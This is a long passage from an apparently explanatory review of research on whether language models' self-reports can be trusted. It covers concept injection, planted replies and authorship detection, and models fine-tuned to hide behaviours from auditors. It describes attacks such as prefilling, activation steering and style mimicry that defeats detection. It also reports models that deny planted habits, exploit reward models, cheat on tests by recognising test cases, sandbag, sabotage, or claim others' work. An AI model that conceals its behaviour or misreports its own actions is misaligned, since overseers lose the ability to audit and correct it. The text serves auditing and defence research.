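Most trials failed. Weak injections often went unnoticed, while strong ones could make the model ramble about the concept or write nonsense. In one trial with the concept "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. The successful reports may also be partly invented, because they often described how the thought felt, and Lindsey could verify only that the model had noticed an injection and named the concept.

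The question's wording mattered too. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, injecting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%. Only two of the 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept.

### Making a model accept a planted word

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to an attack, because the injection makes the model's report less accurate:

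1. The model reads a sentence, and the prompt asks what word comes to mind.
2. The researcher prefills the answer with a random word, such as "bread".
3. The researcher asks whether the model meant to say it or whether it was an accident. The model usually says, correctly, that it was an accident.
4. The researcher repeats the trial but injects the concept of bread while the model reads the sentence, before the planted word appears.

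Opus 4.1 disowned the planted word significantly less often when the concept was injected before the word appeared, and it sometimes invented a reason for having chosen the word. Injecting the concept after the word did not have this effect, which suggests that the model compares the word with its earlier activations. Someone who can change those activations can therefore make the model accept a planted word as its own.

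The model's claim is false in that someone else wrote the word. But the concept was active beforehand, so the model may be accurately reporting activations that someone tampered with. Nguyen and colleagues found that models sometimes claim planted replies as their own even without such tampering.

### Noticing something without knowing what

Later work suggests that models are better at detecting an injection than at identifying the injected concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the main test with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of coherent answers but named the right concept in only 1.3% to 13.9%. Neither model reported an injection in the 30 to 50 trials without one.

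When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Apple was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it instead.

Lederman and Mahowald also tested whether injections make models say yes to other questions. They asked models whether another model had received an injection, whether they felt as though they had hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, Qwen said yes about another model as often as about itself, so its reports at those layers are poor evidence of introspection. Other layers did better, but even at one of these, strong injections led Qwen to claim the feeling of having hands 29% of the time and to say yes to the cow question 16.3%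 of the time, though it said yes more often when asked whether it had received an injection itself. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* found that yes-or-no tests are unreliable for small models, because stronger injections make them say yes more often without making them better at detecting injections.

A model that detects an injected concept but can't identify it may take its answer from the surrounding text. In the original test, the model replies "Ok" after the experiment is explained. Lederman and Mahowald replaced this reply with the name of the concept they were about to inject. Qwen's rate of correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points, while its detection rate rose by at most 11.4. An attacker might be able to plant a misleading word in the same way, but the experiment used only the correct word.

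### Suppressing the report

A model can also contain evidence of an injection that it doesn't report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes how this happens in Gemma3-27B. Some internal features promote the answer "no" by default. Others respond to the injection by weakening those features, and if they weaken them enough, the model answers "yes".

The researchers suspected that training the model to refuse requests had also taught it to deny having thoughts, so they removed the pattern of activations that drives refusals. Detection then rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from zero to 7.3%.

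These figures show that a denial from the original model was only weak evidence against an injection. If half of all trials contain an injection, there is still a 47% chance of one when the original model says it detects nothing. For the altered model, that chance is 28%, and when it reports an injection, it is right about 90% of the time.

Changing a model's internal state can also change what it says about that state. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, researchers injected a concept at one of ten marked positions in a text and asked the model which position they had changed, if any. Gemma-3-12B chose the right position 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, and correctly reported no change in 88% of the trials without an injection. The researchers used only the concepts the model had located best in earlier trials, so it would probably do worse on others.

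They then looked for attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) that affected whether the model reported any change. They reset 32 of these, about 4% of the total, to the values they would have had without an injection. The model then denied any change more often, although the injected concept was still there. Supplying information about the concept's position through other heads did not fully restore the reports. This is close to an attack on the self-report alone, but the study did not test what else the intervention changed.

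### Ratings of happiness and focus

Some studies ask models to rate their own states with a number. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared such ratings with probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They tested eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters in 100 conversations each, asking for a rating from 0 to 9 after every reply.

Over the conversations, average ratings for wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the probe scores for the same states fell. In the combinations of model and state where ratings rose and fell with the probe scores, probe readings taken before the question explained an average of 2.0% of the variation in ratings, compared with 13.6% for readings taken after it.

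Asking the question also shifted the probes' scores by about three standard deviations compared with an ordinary user message, and a question about the length of the last reply shifted them just as much. A rating may therefore reflect the model's state after the question more than the state the researcher wanted to measure. Probe scores taken after the question may also partly reflect the rating the model was about to give.

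The ratings were easy to manipulate. Steering a model towards or away from a state moved its rating in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations, by an average of 0.9 to 2.1 points depending on the state. Steering also changes the state itself, so the new rating isn't necessarily false. But the ratings were not very specific, matching the probe for their own state better than the probes for the other three in only nine of the 32 combinations. Larger models' ratings were no more specific, although the study used only one wording for each question and did not let models reason first.

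### Injected pain

An attacker can make a model's self-report false by changing the inner state it describes while leaving the report the same. For example, if a model always says that nothing is wrong, the attacker can make that claim false by changing the model's state so that something is wrong.

In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) ran an experiment like this with a "pain direction" that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found in open models. This direction is the pattern of activations that separates descriptions of pain from similar descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. The name describes the text used to find the pattern and doesn't imply that a model feels pain.

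Ferrara injected the pain pattern while models answered neutral questions, then asked them what had changed. The pattern can alter an answer, so a model could infer its state by rereading what it wrote. Ferrara therefore compared each report with one the same model gave when it saw only the altered text. Other trials used random patterns that disrupted the model's output as much as the pain pattern did. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), Ferrara's earlier paper on the method, notes that previous studies matched random patterns by size, which doesn't ensure that they disrupt output equally.

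The models almost never reported the state. Qwen2.5-32B never named pain in 2,880 trials. Llama-3.1-8B named it in four of 120 trials under the strongest injection and one wording of the question, but also in three of the 120 when it saw only the text. Keeping the injection on while the model answered made little difference at the strength used in the original research, where models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports.

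However, a probe could distinguish injected pain from injected sadness with at least 98% accuracy just before the model gave its report, so the information was available. The injection also changed the model's choices. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between a button that deleted the user's photographs and one that turned on a desk lamp, it never chose deletion without an injection. With injected pain, it chose deletion in 80% to 83% of trials, compared with 16% to 29% for sadness and 8% to 23% for a random pattern. In a related task, it made 373 harmful choices under injected pain and did not report pain or any change after any of them.

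Ferrara also trained adapters to report the injected states. On the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, the adapters got every held-out task right, so the question format was not the obstacle. But they barely generalized to new states. One adapter trained to report pain but not sadness called sadness "pain" in every trial. A trained reporter can therefore confidently give false reports about states its training didn't cover.

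This shows that a model's failure to report a change is weak evidence that nothing has changed. It doesn't contradict Lindsey's results, because Ferrara tested only two families of models, with at most 32 billion parameters.

### Training a model to describe itself differently

The formatting around a conversation can change how a model describes itself. *As a Language Model* (2026) found that the standard chat format triggers the voice in which models disclaim human qualities, and that steering can produce the same voice.

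Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026), in *When AI Says It Feels*, rewarded five small models for answering questions about feelings, intentions and self-preservation in a human-like way. They trained comparison models with the reward reversed, which pushed the answers towards sounding more machine-like. Such training can produce opposite self-descriptions from the same starting model, so the descriptions are poor evidence about whether the model has feelings.

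Chua and colleagues (2026) trained models on text that claimed consciousness. The models then expressed other views that were not in the training text. They said that they disliked having their reasoning monitored, were sad about being shut down, wanted lasting memory and autonomy, and deserved moral consideration. The effect was strongest in GPT-4.1 and weaker in two open models. The models remained cooperative on practical tasks.

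Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, changed what "I" refers to in five open models by training them on statements that identified the model with one of five things: its weights, the process currently running, its family of models, its goal or its preferences. The statements said when this self would end but expressed no wish for it to continue.

The trained models still became more protective of whatever they identified with. Those trained to identify with their weights rejected a proposal to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than before. The increase was 52 points for models trained to identify with the running process, but only 8 for those trained to identify with their goals. Rejection of the other proposals fell more often than it rose, so the models had not become more resistant to change in general.

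Training also changed the models' views on copying. Before training, the models approved making a copy of themselves that would not improve performance in 15% of answers. Approval rose to between 42% and 53% for the four kinds of self that can exist in several places at once, such as a set of weights, but only to 24% for the running process, which can't. Approval of copying an unrelated system also rose, from zero to between 13% and 29%, so some of the change was a greater acceptance of copying in general.

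Hao and Ho describe these results as changes in behaviour, but they are all answers to multiple-choice questions about imagined situations. The models had no tools and could not copy anything. The new self-descriptions are also hard to call false, because there is no agreement on what a model's "I" refers to.

The experiments therefore differ in what they changed besides the model's words:

| Intervention | What the model said | What else changed |
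|---|---|---|
| Injecting a concept before a planted word | Accepted the word as its own more often | Its earlier activations, but not the word |
| Resetting attention heads | Denied an injection more often | The injected concept remained; other effects untested |
| Injecting the pain pattern | Almost never reported it | Its activations and its choices |
| Training on claims of consciousness | Stated new preferences | It remained cooperative on practical tasks; inner state unknown |
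| Training on what "I" refers to | Stated new views on deletion and copying | Real actions untested; inner state unknown |

### A signature of faithful reports

Researchers can test a self-report by examining how the model produces it. Atkinson and colleagues propose checking whether a model uses the same components to make a decision and to describe it.

The researchers used the models that had learned to choose products for invented characters. Partway through training, Qwen3-32B's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its descriptions of those preferences had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. After further training on choices alone, the figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83. This gave the researchers two versions of the model that chose well, but only the later one accurately described the preferences behind its choices.

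The researchers added a small adapter for a single new character to each version and repeated this to get 32 matched pairs. For every adapter, they estimated how much each component contributed to choosing and how much it contributed to reporting. They calculated the similarity between the two sets of contributions, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no similarity. The average was 0.34 for models that reported accurately and 0.08 for those that didn't. Reporting relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but it relied most on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

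The method doesn't require understanding the report, so it could in principle work on claims that nobody can check. But for now it distinguishes groups of models better than individual ones. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.26 among accurate reporters and 0.10 among inaccurate ones. If the scores followed bell curves, a threshold that only about 2% of inaccurate models passed would also reject about 41% of accurate ones. The setting was also very simple, with five numerical preferences that the researchers had chosen.

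Atkinson and colleagues consider high similarity good evidence of an accurate report, but they do not report testing this against an attacker, and none of their models had learned to misreport on purpose. A model might use the same components to work out its preferences for both tasks and then reverse them when reporting. Something like this may even happen by accident, since the study's 4- and 8-billion-parameter models chose well but tended to describe the opposite of their choices. A test against an attacker would train a model to misreport its preferences while keeping its similarity score high.

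## Can a model tell that someone else wrote part of its reply?

Suppose a company finds a phishing email in its assistant's chat logs. The company needs to fix the assistant if it wrote the email unprompted, but if someone planted the opening words and the assistant continued from there, the company needs to find out who can edit its conversations. The service's records may show who wrote what, but an investigator may also ask the model whether it meant to write the email. If the model accepts planted words as its own, it gives a false account of its intentions, and the company may retrain it instead of looking for the intruder. The model may also disown words it did write, which could lead the company to look for an intruder instead of fixing the model.

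Lindsey made Claude Opus 4.1 accept a planted word by changing its activations. Two studies from June 2026 changed only the text.

### Ten open models and harmful requests

Nguyen and colleagues tested ten models with downloadable weights, from 3 to 70 billion parameters, on 1,085 harmful requests. Each model answered every request naturally, then again with a planted opening that started to comply. Afterward, the researchers asked the model either whether its response was intended or accidental (the intention question) or whether anyone had tampered with it (the tampering question).

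The claim rate is the share of replies that a model accepts as its own, either by saying it meant them or by denying that anyone tampered with them. A model that disowned everything would never accept planted text, so Nguyen and colleagues also calculated a recognition gap:

*P*(claim | natural reply) − *P*(claim | prefilled reply)

Their main results use the intention question and cover only requests where the planted opening changed whether the reply was safe, usually by turning a refusal into a harmful answer. On these requests, the models claimed an average of 25.3% of the prefilled replies.

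| Model | Natural replies claimed | Prefilled replies claimed | Recognition gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 86.8% | 12.7% | 74.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.2% | 8.9% | 34.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.2% | 5.9% | 8.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 67.9% | 77.1% | −9.2 |

Qwen3-14B had the largest gap of the ten models, but it still claimed to have written about 58 of its 456 prefilled replies. Qwen3-4B claimed the smallest share of prefilled replies, but only because it disowned nearly every reply, prefilled or not. If half of all replies were prefilled, about 87% of the replies Qwen3-14B disowned would be prefilled, compared with 52% for Qwen3-4B. Real tampering is presumably much rarer. If it affected one reply in 100, only about 6% of the replies Qwen3-14B disowned would be prefilled.

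In these tests, a model's claim that it intended its reply is partly true, because the model wrote everything after the planted opening. The claim is still misleading, because the model would usually have refused without that opening.

### Recognising harm or recognising authorship

A model could score well in this comparison by disowning all harmful replies, even if it couldn't tell who wrote them, because most of the natural replies were safe and most of the prefilled ones were harmful. Several of the study's other results suggest that this explains much of the result.

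Nguyen and colleagues edited the weights of six models to remove the refusal direction, the pattern of activations that drives refusals. The recognition gap fell to within 6 points of zero in all six, and from 74.1 points to almost zero in Qwen3-14B. In four models, the gap shrank mainly because they claimed more of the prefilled replies as their own. Apparently, the models had disowned harmful replies partly because they tended to refuse, and the edit removed much of that tendency.

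Removing a random direction also narrowed the gap in four of the five models where the researchers tried it, so the refusal direction is not the only one that matters. In Qwen3-14B, removing a random direction worked about as well as removing the refusal direction. Gemma-3-27B gives the clearest evidence that the refusal direction matters. Over all 1,085 requests, its gap was 13.1 points before any change, 17.6 on average after removing a random direction and 2.4 after removing the refusal direction.

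In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a similar change had the opposite effect, making a Gemma model much better at reporting injected concepts. Both results make sense if refusal training pushes models towards denial, since a model is wrong to deny an injected concept but right to deny writing a planted reply.

The researchers also planted harmless openings of the same length, taken from the model's own answers to unrelated general-knowledge questions. Qwen3-14B claimed 84.1% of the resulting replies, about the same share as for its natural replies (83.9%), so it seems to have been reacting to harm. Gemma-3-27B claimed only 14.2%, compared with 48.5% of its natural replies. It was responding to something other than harm, perhaps only to the fact that a passage about photosynthesis didn't answer the question.

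A model can correctly disown a reply and still mislead an investigator about the cause. When Gemma models disowned prefilled replies, they blamed a failure of their safety protocols in 53.1% of their explanations. An investigator who believed this would look for a fault in the model's training instead of looking for an intruder.

### How the question changes the answer

A model asked about its intentions is invited to admit a mistake, whereas one asked about tampering is invited to accuse someone else. Across all 1,085 requests, Qwen3-14B disowned 57.9% of the prefilled replies when asked about its intentions, but denied tampering in 99.9% of them. It also denied tampering in all of its natural replies, so its denials gave almost no information about whether a reply had been prefilled. Llama-3.1-8B did slightly better, denying tampering in 97.5% of its natural replies and 83.4% of its prefilled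 ones.

Whoever writes the system prompt can also change the answers. Nguyen and colleagues tested a system prompt that gave the models a gullible, insecure personality but didn't mention authorship or tampering. The recognition gap on the intention question fell from 41.8 points to −2.9 in Qwen3-14B and from 27.6 to −0.6 in Llama-3.1-8B. They used this prompt to check whether the models were just playing a confident assistant, but the result also shows that an attacker with access to the system prompt could make the answers useless.

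### Training models to recognise their own text

Nguyen and colleagues then trained adapters for nine of the models to claim natural replies and disown prefilled ones. They tried three training methods and tested the results on requests kept out of training. The gap widened in every model with at least 8 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 20.7 points to between 63.0 and 67.0, mostly because the model claimed its natural replies more often, in 71% to 80% of cases instead of 39.9%.

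The models seem to have learned only how to answer the question they were trained on. On the tampering question, which the training didn't include, Llama-3.1-8B's gap shrank from 12.7 points to between 0 and 5.3.

The training also made most of the models easier to attack. Planted openings produced harmful replies from Gemma-3-27B in 39.6% of cases before training and 66% to 68% afterwards. The researchers rechecked the replies with a larger judge model and found that attacks succeeded more often after training in 26 of the 27 combinations of model and training method, although many of the increases were only a few percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a model uses the same weights to assess planted text and to continue it, so training it to answer questions about harmful replies can also change how readily it writes them.

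Recognition training carried over better in another study. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) trained three models to identify their own writing, and training with one test format generally improved results on the others. The difference may be because their recognition tests were always about authorship, whereas Nguyen and colleagues switched from accidents to tampering.

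An attacker can use the same kind of training. St. Amand and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim a Qwen model's writing as its own, and the false claims carried over to other formats. When the trained model ranked answers from several models, it placed Qwen's an average of 1.14 positions higher than it had before the training. A malicious fine-tuner could therefore corrupt both a model's claims of authorship and its judgements of quality.

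### Frontier models and harmless preferences

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided harmful content in their main experiment. They assembled 1,527 questions about everyday preferences, such as whether the model would choose a wildflower garden or a manicured lawn. For each of eight models, they kept only the questions that it answered the same way in seven different wordings, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They then inserted text that argued for the other option, in one of three forms:

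- the start of the model's reasoning, cut off mid-sentence
- the first 25 or so words of its answer
- a complete earlier reply, after which the user asked for a final choice

The researchers measured detection and resistance. Detection means that the model, when asked afterwards, says that someone inserted some of its earlier text. Resistance means that its final answer doesn't follow the inserted text, whether or not it notices the insertion.

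Claude Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 67.6% when the inserted text was reasoning. It never flagged its own untouched text, so this score means that it detected about 35% of the insertions. When Opus 4.5 flagged a reply in this test, that was therefore strong evidence of tampering, but it also accepted many altered replies as its own. If half of the replies contained inserted text, 39% of the replies it accepted would contain some. Half of the eight models almost never detected an insertion.

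These rates depended on how the researchers asked. The standard question required an immediate answer. With stronger questioning, such as letting the model reason first or explaining how insertion works, Opus 4.5 detected up to 95% of the inserted reasoning. Its balanced accuracy on complete earlier replies rose from near chance to about 70%. A warning before the conversation also helped, but it sometimes made Opus 4.5 disown its own untouched replies. For complete earlier replies, the rate of this error rose from 1% to 12%.

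In a separate test with 14 models, Wang and colleagues replaced one reply in an existing conversation and asked the model to continue, without asking about tampering. Fewer than 1% of the continuations mentioned it.

Detection and resistance often came apart in Opus 4.5:

| Inserted text | Detected | Detected but followed | Resisted but not detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the reasoning | about 35% | 11% | 25% |
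| Start of the answer | about 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier reply | 9% | 4% | 28% |

In more than a quarter of the cases where the start of its answer was planted, Opus 4.5 followed the planted preference and then correctly said that someone had inserted text. When a complete earlier reply was planted, it more often returned to its usual preference without detecting the interference. An overseer who looked only at the final choice in those cases would think the attack had failed, even though the model's account of who wrote the earlier reply was false.

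Style mostly determined whether models detected the inserted text, but their resistance to it depended more on which preference it supported. When another model reworded the text, Claude models detected it much more often, but their resistance didn't change consistently. When the text imitated samples of Opus 4.5's own replies, Opus 4.5's detection rates fell to 6% for reasoning and zero for the other two forms. An attacker who can collect a model's ordinary replies could probably evade detection the same way.

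### Other reasons to disown a reply

A model may disown work because the work failed. Wang and colleagues showed models records of software repairs and asked each model whether the repairs were its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim successful repairs than failed ones. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had fixed the bug, but Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed the work and said, "I remember the whole thinking process." Claude Opus 4.6 instead disowned almost everything, including most of its own successful repairs.

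St. Amand and colleagues found the same preference for good work in up to 21 models, which tended to claim the text they considered better and often did worse than chance when a stronger model had written the alternative. Most models still did somewhat better than chance against equally strong writers, so quality didn't explain everything. But when a single text appeared as the model's own earlier reply, which is the situation closest to a real attack, accuracy against equally strong writers was within five percentage points of chance.

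Some models favour one answer. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), most models rarely said that a text was theirs, whoever had written it. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* warns of a bias towards "yes" when researchers ask models whether they detected something. Qwen3-14B has the opposite bias and constantly denies tampering. In either case, a detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms on untouched text.

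Hidden formatting can also reveal that someone else wrote the text. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, the software had added tags to GPT-5.2's messages that were hidden in the normal transcript view. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes cited these tags as evidence that it hadn't written the text. Removing them changed its attribution rate on one set of chat logs by 24 percentage points. An attacker who edits a conversation may not leave such tags, in which case the test would overstate how well the model detects a real intrusion.

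Harmful content is the hardest of these problems to rule out. Wang and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.5 transcripts in which an AI agent did something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research, and the model labeled 88% of them as not its own. But the researchers had no comparable transcripts of misconduct by Opus 4.5 itself, so a model that always denied misconduct would have scored 100%.

Another test suggests that recognising bad content doesn't help much with recognising who wrote it. On questions about ethics and the model's own alignment, Opus 4.5's resistance to inserted reasoning rose from 48.7% to 86.8%, but its balanced accuracy at detecting the insertion fell from 67.2% to 52.7%. When it objected, it criticised the question or said it had overthought its earlier answer, treating the inserted reasoning as its own.

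### Reconciling the results

The two June studies seem to disagree: one found that no model reliably recognised prefilled replies, and the other found substantial awareness in some frontier models. Much of the difference comes from what they tested. Nguyen and colleagues tested open models on harmful requests and asked about intent without mentioning inserted text. Wang and colleagues got their best results from Claude models, on harmless questions, after explicitly describing the attack. Opus 4.5 still missed most insertions when asked the standard question.

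Gemma 3 27B was tested in both studies, and its results depended heavily on the method. Nguyen and colleagues planted harmless openings in its replies, and it disowned most of those replies when asked whether they were accidents. But it almost never detected the insertions made by Wang and colleagues. The openings in the first study were off topic, while those in the second answered the user's question. Gemma may have been good at noticing strange replies without concluding that someone else wrote them.

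A model may also have information about authorship that it uses only when asked in the right way. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that several models continued their own writing with more certainty than other models' writing, even without being asked who wrote the text. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and strongest at about 70 billion.

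They also told Llama-3.1-70B in advance to report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. For example, they asked it to choose a food and prefilled an opening about haggis. In the five subjects where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the model gave a probability of 56% to 99% that its answer was prefilled. Llama-3.3-70B, a closely related model, had a recognition gap of only about 4 points on Nguyen and colleagues' intention question.

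To find out how Llama-3.1-70B detected the prefills, G. and Lindsey replaced its stored activations for the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis. The conversation's text didn't change, but the prefill now matched what the model seemed to have planned. The probability the model gave to having been prefilled fell below 1% in four subjects and to 16% in the fifth. The opposite change could make it report a prefill that didn't exist. This evidence comes from one model and eight pairs of simple prompts, but it supports Lindsey's account of how models judge whether they meant a planted word.

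## Can a model be trained to deny its own behaviour?

Fine-tuning can give a model a habit that the training data never describes. In January 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models can often describe such habits themselves. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated Betley's three tests. They trained one model to prefer risky gambles to safe payments, another to write insecure code, and others to steer a conversation until the other person said a chosen word. They then asked each model about its habit, for example whether it preferred risk or safety. The risk-seeking model always described itself correctly. The model trained on insecure code did so in 82% to 85% of answers, and the models trained to elicit a word did so in 56% to 72%.

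Steering a model in one fixed direction alone produced almost the same self-descriptions as fine-tuning. A constant push towards risk may make the model both choose gambles and write "risk" when asked about its preferences.

These findings made questioning look like a promising way to audit models. Auditors could ask a model about a habit without having to guess when it would appear, which they must do to test for it.

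Later work is less encouraging. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models, including frontier ones, to predict their own behaviour in different situations, such as how often they would abandon a right answer when a user objected. The predictions had an average correlation of only 0.04 with what the models did. When the models were asked about AI agents in general, the correlation was 0.16. This test is harder than Betley and colleagues' because the models had to predict how a habit varies between situations, not whether they have it.

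A model can also follow a rule that it can't state. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model to avoid five ingredients, including garlic and butter, but didn't train it to deny doing so. The model then left out all five for about 90% of dishes, up from 4%. But when asked which ingredients it would avoid, it named fewer of the five than it had before fine-tuning, although the average was below one both times. It still knew something about its own behaviour, because the ingredients it said it would use predicted its choices with 87.8% accuracy.

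Behaviours that appear only in rare circumstances are especially hard to discover by asking the model. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites earlier work showing that models' self-descriptions become much less reliable when a narrow trigger controls the behaviour.

### The auditing game

Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to conceal its objective, then challenged investigators to find it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, later rebuilt the model and described how it was made. The model was first trained on invented documents about reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to these documents, reward models favour 52 strange habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit these supposed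 preferences and to hide that it was doing so. Concealment fitted the objective because, according to the same documents, reward models give very low scores to answers that blame a habit on flawed training.

Four teams of people investigated the original model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that success relied heavily on samples of the training data. The team that failed had no access to that data, and most customers and outside auditors don't either.

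Anthropic later gave the same challenge to an AI investigator. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), it succeeded in 13% of attempts and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many investigators raised the success rate to 42%. As with the human teams, searching the training data was important, and so were tools for examining the model's internals.

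In the replication, a user asked the model why it gave a probability both as a percentage and as odds. Before the concealment training, the model attributed this to biases in its training. Afterwards, it said that it simply found the format helpful. In automated interrogations, admissions fell almost to zero, even when the questioner already knew the secret. The model still exploited the supposed preferences as often as before, so the concealment training had made its self-reports less accurate without changing its behaviour.

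### Fifty-six models that deny their habits

Testing one model can't show whether concealment works in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every reply. Others depend on the context, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers or subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy.

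Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to admit its behaviour. The weaker version taught models to give unrevealing answers to probing questions, and the stronger version also penalised admissions. Each behaviour therefore appears in four models, one for each combination of how the behaviour was taught and which version of the training against admission followed.

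Sheshadri and colleagues measured the effect with questions that had not appeared in training, some with prefills designed to draw out an admission. Without training against admission, models that had learned from conversations admitted their behaviour about 9% of the time, and those that had learned from documents about 51%. After the stronger training, the rates were about 1% and 2%. All 56 models still displayed their behaviour more than the original Llama did.

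These rates come from the first version of the models. An error in the data for the stronger training had taught some of them to write the user's next message after their own. The researchers later found the error and retrained the affected models, and the stronger training still produced the fewest admissions.

The starting rate of 9% is much lower than the rates in Bozoukov and colleagues' tests, probably because the questions contained fewer hints. A choice between "risk" and "safety" reveals what the question is about. The models trained on documents had also been given descriptions of their own behaviour, which they could repeat without any other knowledge of how they behave.

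A calculation shows how much less informative denials became after the training. Suppose that half of the models an auditor examines have a hidden behaviour, and that the rest never falsely admit to one, though real models sometimes do. If the models learned from documents, a single denial lowers the chance of a hidden behaviour from 50% to 33% before the training, but only to 49.5% after the stronger training. If they learned from conversations, a denial lowers the chance only to 48% even without the training.

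### Finding a behaviour without an admission

Sheshadri and colleagues then had an AI investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, try to identify each hidden behaviour. It could always chat with the model, and in most tests it had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. This test is lenient, since an investigator could include a common fault such as flattery among its guesses without much evidence.

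| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and batches of text completions | 58.0% |
| Chat and batches of simulated user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and batches of prefilled replies | 51.6% |
| Chat and summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat with the model steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

Ordinary chat worked as often as it did because a model can deny a habit and still display it. The investigator reliably identified models that flattered users, promoted themselves or tried to form emotional bonds, because these habits showed in normal replies. It also identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone.

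Training a model to deny a behaviour hides rare behaviours much better than common ones. An investigator has a 99% chance of seeing a habit within two conversations if it appears in 90% of them, but less than a 5% chance of seeing it in 50 conversations if it appears in one in 1,000. Truthful answers would be most valuable for rare behaviours, but models describe these poorly even when they haven't been trained to deny them.

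The best tools avoided questioning the assistant directly. In text completion, the model continues a piece of ordinary text outside the chat format, so it isn't in the role where it learned to deny its behaviour. A helper model writes up to 100 varied openings and collects the continuations.

Simulated user messages work similarly, except that the model writes the user's side of the conversation. The model that favoured Anthropic researchers invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator used these messages to decide what to test, and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions with the weaker training against admission. It rarely found the behaviour through chat alone.

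Text completion's success rate, which averaged 58.0%, differed greatly between the two kinds of model. On models trained on documents, it succeeded 86.6% of the time after the weaker training against admission and 82.6% after the stronger. The overall average implies a success rate of only about 31% on models trained on conversations. The hardest models to audit were those trained on conversations that also received the stronger training against admission. On these, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most did worse.

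### Why good evidence did not always help

Some tools produced useful evidence that the investigator never saw or didn't understand. When the investigator had to write its own text completions, it didn't use the tool at all in two-thirds of runs, and its success rate was no better than with chat alone. Much of the later improvement therefore came from having a helper model write the completions.

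Other tools distracted the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these. After reading Petri's summaries, it tested models only about a third as often, and in half of those runs it pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that it would almost never have considered otherwise.

The investigator didn't always guess correctly, even with relevant evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases. A tool for reading the model's internal features found some related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator then asked generic coding questions. Petri's summaries of another model accurately described its growing enthusiasm during a conversation, but the investigator mistook this for an attempt to please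 the user.

An auditor with a specific suspicion might do better with these tools than the investigator did, because evidence for a behaviour is easier to recognise once someone has named it. Researchers have also trained adapters that can recover some of the behaviours models deny.

### From planted denials to real models

These experiments show that someone who can fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model can give it a habit and train it to almost never admit to that habit. But the experiments can't show how often this happens, because researchers planted all the behaviours and denials.

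It isn't clear whether real cases would be easier or harder to detect. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a similar game at the UK AI Security Institute with models that hid their abilities. They argue that planting a behaviour directly imitates a malicious developer well, but may produce models harder to detect than those that go wrong by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in a model's activations, so planted behaviours may instead be easier to find than ones that emerge from ordinary training.

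The models were also much weaker than today's frontier systems. A stronger model has been tested, but only on behaviour that nobody tried to hide from auditors. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. A researcher using an automated auditor correctly classified all five within two hours.

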